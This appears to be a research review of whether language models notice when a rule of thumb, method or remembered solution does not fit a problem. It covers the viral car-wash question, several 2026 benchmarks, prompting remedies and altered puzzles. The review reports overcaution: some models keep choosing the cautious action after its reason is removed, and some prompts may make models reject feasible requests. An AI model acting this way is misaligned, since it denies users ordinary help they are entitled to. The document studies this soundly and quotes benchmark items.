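# Whether AI systems can tell when their strategy does not fit the problem

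## What does it mean to judge whether a strategy fits a problem?

Judging whether a strategy fits a problem means working out whether the problem meets the conditions the strategy needs to work. This is a separate skill from carrying the strategy out. Suppose a cook knows that one loaf of bread needs 500 grams of flour and 40 minutes in the oven, and wants to bake two. Doubling both numbers gives the right amount of flour but an oven time of 80 minutes, which will burn the bread, because two loaves side by side bake in about the same time as one. The cook multiplied correctly both times but wrongly assumed that oven time grows with the number of loaves.

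An artificial intelligence (AI) system can also fail by correctly carrying out a method that does not suit the problem. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026) that current AI systems are particularly weak at matching their strategy to the task, and suggest that this weakness causes much of the systems' trouble in unfamiliar environments. Testing these claims experimentally requires definitions that distinguish this weakness from others that look like it.

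A strategy is any procedure for getting from a problem to an answer or an action, including recalling the solution to a similar problem. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses few cues and works only where those cues track the right answer. Picking the fullest restaurant on the street, for example, relies on a single cue that is good where local people eat but poor next to a coach station. An analytic method is a step-by-step procedure, such as a calculation or a statistical test, that is valid only if its assumptions hold. The cook's doubling is an analytic method that assumes proportionality, which holds for flour but not for time. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), observe that most heuristics are arguably neither rational nor irrational in themselves, since their rationality depends on how well they fit the problem. The cook's case suggests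 that the same is true of calculations.

The AI systems in this report are mainly large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It can change the answer because the model reads it as it continues writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Many models also work as agents, taking actions such as running code or using a website. They act through a harness, the software around the model that controls what information the model receives and keeps and what actions it can take. The harness matters to strategy fit because a model can hardly learn from a failed attempt if the harness has deleted the record of it.

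### Monitoring, control and the four steps

Judging whether a strategy fits a problem is part of what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell set out metacognition as a subject of study in 1979. On his account, people choose strategies by drawing on explicit knowledge of which strategy suits which purpose. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, made the idea more exact by dividing thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. The meta-level monitors the work using information from the object level, and controls it by sending back information that starts, continues or stops an action.

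The two can come apart. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, like a time traveller whom the rules forbid to affect history. A language model would be in that position if its chain of thought contained the remark that a method was failing and the model went on using the method anyway. Monitoring would have worked and control would not. (In AI policy, "control" often means the oversight of AI by people. In metacognition it means only a system's steering of its own thinking.)

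To test the skill, it helps to split it into four steps: represent the problem, predict which strategy will work, watch for signs of failure, and switch strategies.

Representing the problem means picking out the features that determine which strategies apply. The cook has to see that each loaf needs its own flour but both loaves bake at the same time.

Prediction draws on what the thinker knows about strategies. Nelson and Narens describe this knowledge as a table. Each row is a strategy, each column is a kind of material to be learned, and each cell holds an estimate of how fast that strategy works on that material. The thinker must first decide which column a problem belongs in. If they pick the wrong column, they will choose the wrong strategy even when every estimate in the table is accurate.

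Watching starts once the strategy is running. A cook who looks through the oven door at 40 minutes and sees that the crust is already dark has a warning that the timer does not give. People often miss warnings of this kind. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, participants were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly in the coming test. They then recalled 49% of the items, having stopped studying because they wrongly judged that they knew the material. One reason for such errors is that people mistake ease for accuracy. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry, fluent processing often does go with a correct answer, but people reasoning in a hurry overlook relevant aspects of the problem, and the fluency of their own responses creates an illusion that they are correct.

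Switching means acting on the warning, as when the cook takes the loaves out although the timer has 40 minutes left. It requires an alternative, and it usually has a drawback, since the work already done may be lost.

A failure at any of the four steps can end in the same burnt loaf, so an experiment that records only final answers will show that something went wrong but not at which step. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that any test of wise reasoning should judge the process that led to an outcome as well as the outcome.

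### The formal version

Computer scientists met the same problem in choosing between programs. In 1976 John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, which is to determine which of a set of algorithms will perform best on a particular instance of a problem. This matters because the best algorithm overall is often not the best for a given instance. At the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, the best of 35 programs in one track solved 77% of 300 problems. Picking the best program for each problem would have solved 92%.

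Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, connected Rice's problem to psychology. They treated it as a special case of metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason, and derived a method that beat existing ones at choosing between sorting algorithms. They then applied the theory to the way people choose strategies. Lieder and Griffiths developed this into a general account. They define the value of computation (VOC) of using strategy *s* on problem *x* as

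VOC(*s*, *x*) = E[ *U*(*s*(*x*); *x*) − cost(*s*, *x*) ]

In this formula, *s*(*x*) is the action the strategy produces, *U* is the value of that action, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The cost is mainly time, because the longer a strategy runs, the more the thinker gives up by not doing something else. The best strategy for a problem is the one with the highest VOC. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, use a similar trade-off to model how people interpret explanations of AI decisions.

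The difficulty is that nobody can read the VOC off a problem in advance. What the thinker can see is a set of features *f*(*x*). For a gamble, these might be the number of options, the spread of the probabilities and the range of the payoffs. The thinker needs a rule *m* that assigns a strategy to each combination of features, and the best rule is the one that maximises

Σ *P*(*x*) · VOC( *m*(*f*(*x*)), *x* )

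where the sum runs over all the problems that the environment can present and *P*(*x*) is the frequency of each. If a familiar problem and an altered one share every feature that the thinker registers, no rule can assign them different strategies. This is the formal counterpart of a failure to represent the problem. The frequencies *P* matter as well. A rule that is best in one environment can be poor in another where the once-rare cases are common, even though no single problem has become harder.

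The rule also has to be quick to apply. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a full cost-benefit analysis would usually take much longer than running the most accurate strategy, and that reasoning about reasoning could go on forever. They propose that people learn from experience to predict each strategy's accuracy and running time from a problem's features, and then choose the strategy with the best predicted trade-off between the two.

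There is evidence that people adapt in roughly this way. Lieder and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants repeatedly chose between investments. Participants learned within minutes to rely on a single attribute when it alone determined the better investment, and they learned to combine several when it did not. This result alone does not prove that they were judging individual problems, because they could have learned which strategy works best on average. *When to use which heuristic*, an earlier paper by Lieder and Griffiths (2015), compared the two explanations. Models that learn each strategy's average success could explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one type. The metareasoning model could also explain how people handle a mixture of types and change strategy from one decision to the next.

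Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. Strategy A has no penalty and succeeds on 95% of familiar problems but only 10% of altered ones. Strategy B succeeds on 80% of both but has a penalty of 0.05 per use, so it averages 0.75 on either kind. A system that judges fit perfectly uses A on every familiar problem and B on every altered one.

If 5% of problems are altered, always using A scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075, and the detector scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.94. If 60% are altered, the scores are 0.44 and 0.83.

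| Average earnings per problem (invented figures) | 5% altered | 60% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 0.9075 | 0.44 |
| Always use B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Perfect detector of fit | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Compared with always using A, the detector gains 0.65 on each altered problem and nothing on the rest. Its average advantage per problem is 0.0325 in the familiar environment and 0.39 in the new one, twelve times as much, so a test made up almost entirely of familiar problems would show little difference between the two systems.

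Real detectors also raise false alarms, which can outweigh the benefit of detection when most problems are familiar. Each familiar problem that the detector wrongly hands to B loses 0.20. With 5% of problems altered, a detector that catches every altered problem but also flags more than about 17% of the familiar ones does worse than a system that never checks. With 60% altered, even a detector that flags every problem, which amounts to always using B, does much better than always using A.

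That comparison also shows that good results in a new environment don't prove that a system can recognise altered problems. A system that received feedback after each answer could learn to use B throughout and earn 0.75 without ever recognising one. The detector doesn't need a run of failures before switching to B, and it keeps using A where A is better.

### Why confidence is a different matter

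Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. A calibrated system is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration concerns the answer, whereas strategy fit concerns whether the method suits the problem.

In the invented example, when 60% of problems are altered, a system that always used A and reported 44% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its average score would be 0.44 when 0.83 was possible. A more discerning system might report 95% confidence in A on familiar problems and 10% on altered ones. It would also be calibrated, and its low confidence would be a useful warning. But low confidence in A is a reason to switch only if another strategy would do better, and it doesn't show how well B would do. If B succeeded on 5% of altered problems, the right decision would be to stay with A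 and expect to fail.

Researchers who study human memory also treat these as separate judgements. Nelson and Narens class confidence in an answer as a judgement about a response already given. An ease-of-learning judgement is made before learning and can concern which strategies will make it easiest. This is one of three forward-looking judgements they distinguish, and they report that the three do not correlate highly, even though all concern the same person's memory. This is a reason to be cautious about using one measure of self-knowledge in place of the others.

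Johnson and colleagues note that existing tests of metacognition have concentrated on calibration. They find this understandable because the methods are well developed, work even with animals, and can separate how well someone performs a task from how well they judge their performance. But they object that these tests use only well-defined laboratory tasks, which are far from the everyday problems in which choosing an approach is most of the difficulty.

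### The thesis of Johnson and colleagues

Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, approach strategy fit through the study of human wisdom. They see wisdom as a way of coping with intractable problems, meaning problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. They say people handle these problems with object-level and metacognitive strategies.

Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions. They include heuristics, analytic methods, and narrative thinking. In narrative thinking, a person uses causal knowledge and analogies to build a mental model of a situation and imagine how it will unfold. A person has many object-level strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost", though each is sound advice on some occasions. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones through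 three processes.

- Input-seeking obtains the information that a strategy needs. A political consultant who plans for several election outcomes has to check that he has the relevant facts and fill any gaps.
- Conflict resolution selects the best strategy when several disagree. An eminent cardiologist may have to choose between trusting her own judgement and trusting a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better.
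- Outcome monitoring checks whether the result is plausible. A mother who usually tells her quarrelling children to put their relationship before money should question that advice if one child is taking advantage of the other.

These processes correspond fairly well to the four steps. Input-seeking helps represent the problem, and outcome monitoring is a form of watching for failure. Conflict resolution covers both predicting which strategy will work and switching to it.

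Johnson and colleagues use the term "perspectival metacognition" for the skills of coordinating different points of view, which they consider the most neglected in AI. One is intellectual humility, the awareness of what one does and does not know. Another is context adaptability, the ability to identify what makes a situation comparable with others or distinct from them, which comes closest to judging strategy fit. The cardiologist uses these skills in sequence. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, so her usual strategies are inappropriate. She asks her colleague, considers whether this patient's circumstances make the colleague's knowledge less relevant, and then adopts his view.

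Johnson and colleagues extend this account of people to machines by analogy. A system can lack robustness by being unreliable, biased or inflexible. An unreliable system gives very different outputs for similar inputs, either because it applies a different strategy each time or because its strategy produces inconsistent results. A system with better monitoring would check whether it made sense to treat comparable cases differently. A biased system is wrong in a predictable direction, and a wiser one would look for gaps in its training data and correct for them. An inflexible system does worse on novel inputs, where a wiser one would lower its confidence and try to reduce the uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues expect similar benefits for AI systems' ability to explain themselves, cooperate and avoid harm.

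The argument is strongest for inflexibility. In the invented example, the system that always uses strategy A is inflexible in this sense, and the ability to detect poor fit would fix it. The argument is weaker for bias, because Johnson and colleagues themselves say that biased outputs usually result from biased inputs, and a system can apply a suitable strategy to skewed data. Noticing the skew is useful, but it is a different ability from choosing the strategy.

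Their article is an opinion piece and reports no new experiments. They suggest that weak metacognition leads to poor robustness, and support this with an analogy to humans and with other researchers' findings. They grant that current models have rudimentary metacognition, and suspect that both training and architecture limit it.

The scope of the thesis also limits how it can be tested. Johnson and colleagues are mainly concerned with intractable and value-laden problems, many of them ill-structured, meaning that they lack a fixed goal, a complete statement or an agreed method of solution. Lieder and Griffiths's formula does not work well on several of these. If values conflict and there is no common scale, nobody can specify *U*. If nobody can list the possible outcomes, nobody can average over them. If the underlying process keeps changing, past frequencies are a poor guide to *P*. The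 formula works better on problems that lie outside a system's experience but still have a right answer, and an experimenter can most easily mark a choice of strategy as correct or mistaken on these problems.

Johnson and colleagues count checking one's memory or reasoning on a well-structured task as metacognition, but not as the perspectival kind, which they regard as the weak link. An experiment that changes one fact in a puzzle and scores the answer can show whether a model adapts when a strategy stops fitting, but not how it would advise the mother with the quarrelling children. A model might do well at one and badly at the other.

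## Do models notice when a rule of thumb does not apply?

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread quickly, and according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI sceptics took the failures as confirmation that the systems are not very intelligent.

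The rule of thumb "short distance, so walk" relies on a single cue. It works for errands such as buying a coffee, where only the person has to arrive. On a trip to the car wash, the car has to get there too, whether the distance is 50 metres or 5 kilometres, so distance is no longer a guide to the right answer. The question does not state that the car must be there, so a model has to infer this from the purpose of the trip.

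Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times. Five models chose driving, the correct answer, every time, and 33 never did. The wrong answers usually explained that a 50-metre walk is quick and saves fuel, which is true but irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, and then recommended walking. Many people also got the question wrong. When 10,000 people chose between two buttons, 71.5% chose "drive".

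The reasoning behind some right answers was as strange as the reasoning behind the wrong ones. On a first run, Perplexity's model Sonar correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs it repeated the argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the condition, and a good test needs to show whether the condition influenced the choice.

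### What happens as the distance changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for that influence in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With such a model, researchers can read the exact probability of each possible next word. Li and colleagues computed a score for each distance *d*:

*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a negative score means the reverse. At a score of 2, "walk" is about seven times as probable. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop.

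For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, distance would be irrelevant and the curve would be flat and below zero. If the model instead treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the short walk, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

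*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + *δ*

where *δ* is a roughly constant negative number.

All seven models produced the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. In Qwen3-32B, for example, the score at 10 metres was +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car had some effect, but "walk" was still more than a hundred times as probable as "drive" for the car wash. "Drive" became the more probable answer at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so at 1 kilometre the model still favoured walking to the car wash and leaving the car at home.

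Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, though like the others it shifted further towards driving as the distance grew. It only weakly preferred walking even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so a modest shift was enough to make it prefer driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used a slightly different question and asked for reasons, the same model recommended driving only once in ten runs.

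A model could understand the condition and still produce a sloping curve. Distance is an extra reason to drive, so the model might be confident at 50 metres and more confident at 50 kilometres. What matters for the user is whether the score stays below zero. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that could not provide the service the user needed. The curves again shared a shape, but five of six models preferred the suitable shop at every price. The method also measures the probabilities before the model has written any reasoning, so it captures a first inclination that a chain of thought might correct.

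### Beyond the car wash

To see how widely the problem occurs, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Each of its main scenarios contains a tempting cue, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a shop with a promising name. An unstated condition then rules out the tempting action. The conditions fall into five families:

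- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the method has to be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: a precondition has to hold, which rules out driving on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the business has to offer the service, which rules out a petrol station that does not repair tyres.
- Procedure: the user has to complete an earlier step or arrive within opening hours.

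Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and another language model graded the answers. Mean accuracy was 84.2% on the 142 basic prompts in which a condition applied. It was only 61.5% on the presence prompts, where something had to travel with the person, against 81.7% to 93.3% in the other four families. GPT-5.4 scored 99.4% on capability and 60.6% on presence. The models' trouble was concentrated in the presence prompts rather than extending to unstated conditions in general, since they usually recognised that nobody can carry a sofa home. Presence scores ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

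Models were also less accurate when the cue was stronger, consistent with the distance experiment. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios, each in three versions with cues of different strength. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres away, ten minutes away on foot or two miles away. Mean accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest.

HOB also contains rewritten prompts in which the condition no longer applies and the tempting action is right. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, and mean accuracy fell to 73.9%. Some models may therefore have got the original prompts right by habitually choosing the more cautious action. The results do not establish this, because the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by about ten words on average and the grading model was not always reliable on them.

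### Why each question needs a partner

If someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is sensible. A model that understands why the car matters will change its answer from "drive" to "walk", but one that has only learned to say "drive" will not. Both would get full marks on a benchmark that only includes questions about washing the car.

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to separate them. It has 100 minimal pairs, each made up of two questions that differ only in the fact that should change the answer. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that is easy to carry. For each pair, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version, and two auditors had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed.

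The measure of success is selectivity:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Here *p*A is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the condition is active, and *p*R is how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the condition. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that always or never chooses the cautious action scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters, at 0.96 and 0.10, score 0.87 when calculated from unrounded figures.

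| | Condition active (*p*A) | Condition removed (*p*R) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Always cautious (hypothetical) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The pairs changed the ranking of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the active questions alone, because it never missed a condition that applied. It ranks fourth on selectivity, because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it kept choosing the cautious action after the reason for it was gone. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a condition that applied. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates how well each model distinguishes the two cases, most of all for GPT-5.4.

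Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, whereas walking to the car wash without the car achieves nothing. A model that is unsure of the facts could reasonably be cautious by habit, but that is different from recognising when caution is necessary.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, slightly above the human reference of 0.867. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so the difference is too small to show that it is better than people. The human score is probably too high, though, because the benchmark's scenarios were selected using the same ratings. The result is evidence against the general claim that language models cannot tell when a heuristic stops applying. The other nine models scored below the human raters, some far below.

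The original weakness also persisted in only some models. On the 16 presence scenarios, the ten models together chose the right action 73% of the time when the condition was active, compared with at least 92% in every other scenario family. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time.

Li and colleagues then tried stating the condition, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. To control for the added words, they also tried an irrelevant clause of similar length about the colour of the couch's cover. Stating the condition raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. These models could use the condition once it was stated. They had failed at the earlier step of working out that the condition mattered, which is part of representing the problem.

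Automatic grading can introduce the same bias as one-sided questions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers using notes that described the condition in the active version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes. CORE-100 avoids this problem because models choose between two labelled options, which a simple program can score.

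### Noticing the problem and carrying on

The car wash question offers the right answer as an option. A harder test is whether a model will object when the user has already chosen a method that cannot work. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 such requests in a benchmark called SaliTrap. One gives the width of an open funnel, a worker's walking pace and the cost of each trip, and asks how many trips the worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand in the funnel. The correct response is that the funnel cannot be used to carry the sand, because the sand will run out of the bottom.

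The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the flaw and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty. They tested drafts on four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rewrote those in which the models spotted the flaw, and kept the ones that exposed a failure.

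GLM-5.1 identified the flaw and stopped in 27.1% of cases, but in 44.0% it identified the flaw and carried on with the task. In the latter cases, the model seems to have monitored the problem successfully but failed to control its response. Wu and colleagues also report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a flaw, but that figure excludes the cases in which it stopped. When they asked GLM-5.1 and three other models about the flawed premise without the surrounding task, the models rejected it in at least 90% of the cases where they had previously gone along with it, so in most of these cases they knew enough to reject it.

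However, the label "complied" may be too harsh for some responses, because under the grading instructions it applies to any answer that points out the flaw early and then calculates at length. If an answer says that a funnel cannot hold sand and then gives the number of trips for a bucket of the same size, the user has still been warned.

Wu and colleagues call the underlying tendency salience bias, meaning that prominent details such as numbers lead the model to start calculating before it has checked that the task makes sense. As evidence, they report that models did worse on questions with more numbers. But they compared different questions instead of adding numbers to the same one, so the questions with more numbers may also have been harder for other reasons.

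DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of the SaliTrap traps. SaliTrap's questions were deliberately chosen to be difficult, which must explain part of the gap, but the format probably matters too. In CORE-100, a model has to pick the better of two actions, which prompts it to compare them, whereas the sand question requires only a number of trips and a schedule. A model may choose well between two strategies and still not check whether a strategy fits the problem when it is the only one presented.

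### Making the model state its goal

An obvious remedy for models that overlook the purpose of a trip is to make them state it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended driving in none of 20 trials without special instructions. It did so in 17 of 20 when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding, a format called STAR that Jo borrowed from job interviews.

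How the model described the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successes it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task in terms of the person. Supplying relevant facts helped much less. When the prompt described the user's car and said it was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only six of 20 trials. In the trials without STAR, the model corrected nearly all its errors when asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, so it had the information it needed but had not used it in its first answer.

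The remedy failed in most trials when it was placed inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When they were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from a commercial interview-coaching product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one response, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four headings, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

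That explanation is plausible, since a model writes one word at a time and cannot revise its opening. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not test the suspect instructions separately. The follow-up also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the perfect score does not show how much the STAR format contributed. Both studies used one question and one model each, and neither included a version in which walking was right, so a prompt that made Sonnet always say "drive" would have scored the same.

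Wu and colleagues' tests of possible remedies also lack feasible tasks for comparison. Telling models to check first whether a task is physically possible raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of all requests would also raise its score. Only a matching set of feasible tasks could show whether the prompt makes models wrongly reject those too.

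Li and colleagues tested three instructions on CORE-100 with four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. The researchers preregistered all 12 comparisons before collecting the data. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only one improvement in selectivity, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it was told to break down the goal. The same instruction appeared to lower GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.06.

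The instruction to list conditions shows how one-sided scoring can hide a loss. On CORE-100, it barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on active questions but made the model choose the cautious action 5 percentage points more often when the condition was absent. On HOB, the same instruction had seemed to help, raising the share of all 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly ten times out of ten from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout also improved overall, but only on prompts where the condition did not apply. Where the condition did apply, the model's score on the same strict measure fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

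A fourth instruction asked models to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. Li and colleagues excluded this instruction from the main analysis because it hints at what the test measures. It backfired with DeepSeek R1, which began to apply conditions that were absent. The model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on the active questions barely changed.

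These results do not refute Jo's first finding. Li and colleagues did not test their instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three of their four models already answered more than 90% of the active questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. They also used only one wording of each instruction. Stating the goal may well help a particular model get a particular question right, but there is little evidence so far that it makes models better at telling when a condition matters.

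### Newer models and a famous question

Later tests of the car wash question suggest that many models improve when they reason before answering. In May 2026, chorrocks tried a version of it for *The Carwash Test, Part II* in the chat products that ordinary subscribers use. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with reasoning off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in a mode that lets the model decide how much to reason. Grok 4.3 failed in the equivalent mode after reasoning for two seconds, but passed in its slower "Expert" setting, which the user has to select. More reasoning did not always help, as Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode. Most of these results come from a single run.

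By then the question had been circulating for months, and a model might pass because its training data or a web search included the answer. In one poll by Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving and mentioned the AI car wash test in its explanation. Some models still fail, though. Opper's undated poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, recorded 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving.

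Paired questions offer some protection against memorised answers, because "drive" is the wrong answer for someone buying a gift card. Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be the newest model with a published result on the driving question. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, it recommended driving and explained that the dirty car would otherwise still be at home. It answered only once, and the poll did not include the gift-card question.

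## Do models notice when a familiar problem has changed?

A remembered solution can mislead a model, just as a rule of thumb can. The short distance in the car wash question may lead a model to the wrong answer, and so may remembering the original version of a well-known puzzle that has been altered. Psychologists call a person's tendency to persist with a familiar solution when it no longer works, or when a better one is available, the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set.

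Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942) with puzzles about measuring water. Participants had three jars of known size and had to measure out a given amount. In one early puzzle, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

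The same recipe solved the next few puzzles. Participants then got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units with a target of 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Most participants who had practised the recipe kept using it, while people who had not practised it nearly always found the shorter method.

A later puzzle used jars of 28, 76 and 3 units with a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, but the short way (28 − 3) gives the right answer. Many practised participants failed to solve the puzzle, though hardly anyone without the practice found it difficult.

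A familiar solution can also keep experts from finding a better one. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known sequence of five moves and a less familiar one of three. Asked for the shortest win, the players found the familiar sequence and said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the sequence they had already found. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence failed, players of similar strength found the shorter win.

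The players sincerely said they were searching, but they were hardly doing so. A model's chain of thought could be just as misleading if the model wrote that it was taking a fresh look at the problem and then repeated the old solution. In a companion study the same year, the three psychologists found that the effect was weaker in more expert players.

### Ruling out other explanations

A wrong answer to an altered problem may mean that someone clung to an old method, but the altered problem may also be harder, or the person may have misread it. Luchins could rule out difficulty because he had a comparison group who solved the puzzles without the practice. Researchers who test a finished language model rarely have a copy that was not trained on the original problem, so they need other checks.

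The wrong answer is often informative. Someone who measures out 42 units when the target is 25 has almost certainly used the old recipe, whereas someone who is bad at subtraction could get any number. Researchers can ask the person to restate the puzzle, which would reveal a misreading, or tell them the right method to see whether they can carry it out. To rule out difficulty as the cause of a failure, researchers can also compare the altered problem with an unfamiliar one that is equally hard, or make the altered version easier than the original.

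### Puzzles and competition problems

In the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The player may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three.

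In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the right answer is to stay. The doors hide a car and two sheep, one of which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The player wants this "golden sheep" and can recognise it, but the host cannot tell the sheep apart. The host opens one of the other doors, choosing at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

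The player's first choice was equally likely to be any of the three:

- If it was the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one.
- If it was the ordinary sheep, the host had to reveal the golden one, which did not happen.
- If it was the car, the host had an even chance of revealing the ordinary sheep.

The probability that the player already has the golden sheep is therefore

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

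In the classic puzzle, the host can never reveal the prize. Here he could have revealed it by accident, so the fact that he didn't is evidence that the player already has it.

Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a chain of thought, and asked every question four times. They report that "several" models answered "switch" but give no count. A model that carried over the classic solution would give that answer, but with only three possible answers, a model could also reach it through a slip in the intricate calculation. This one puzzle shows that some models make the error, but not how common it is.

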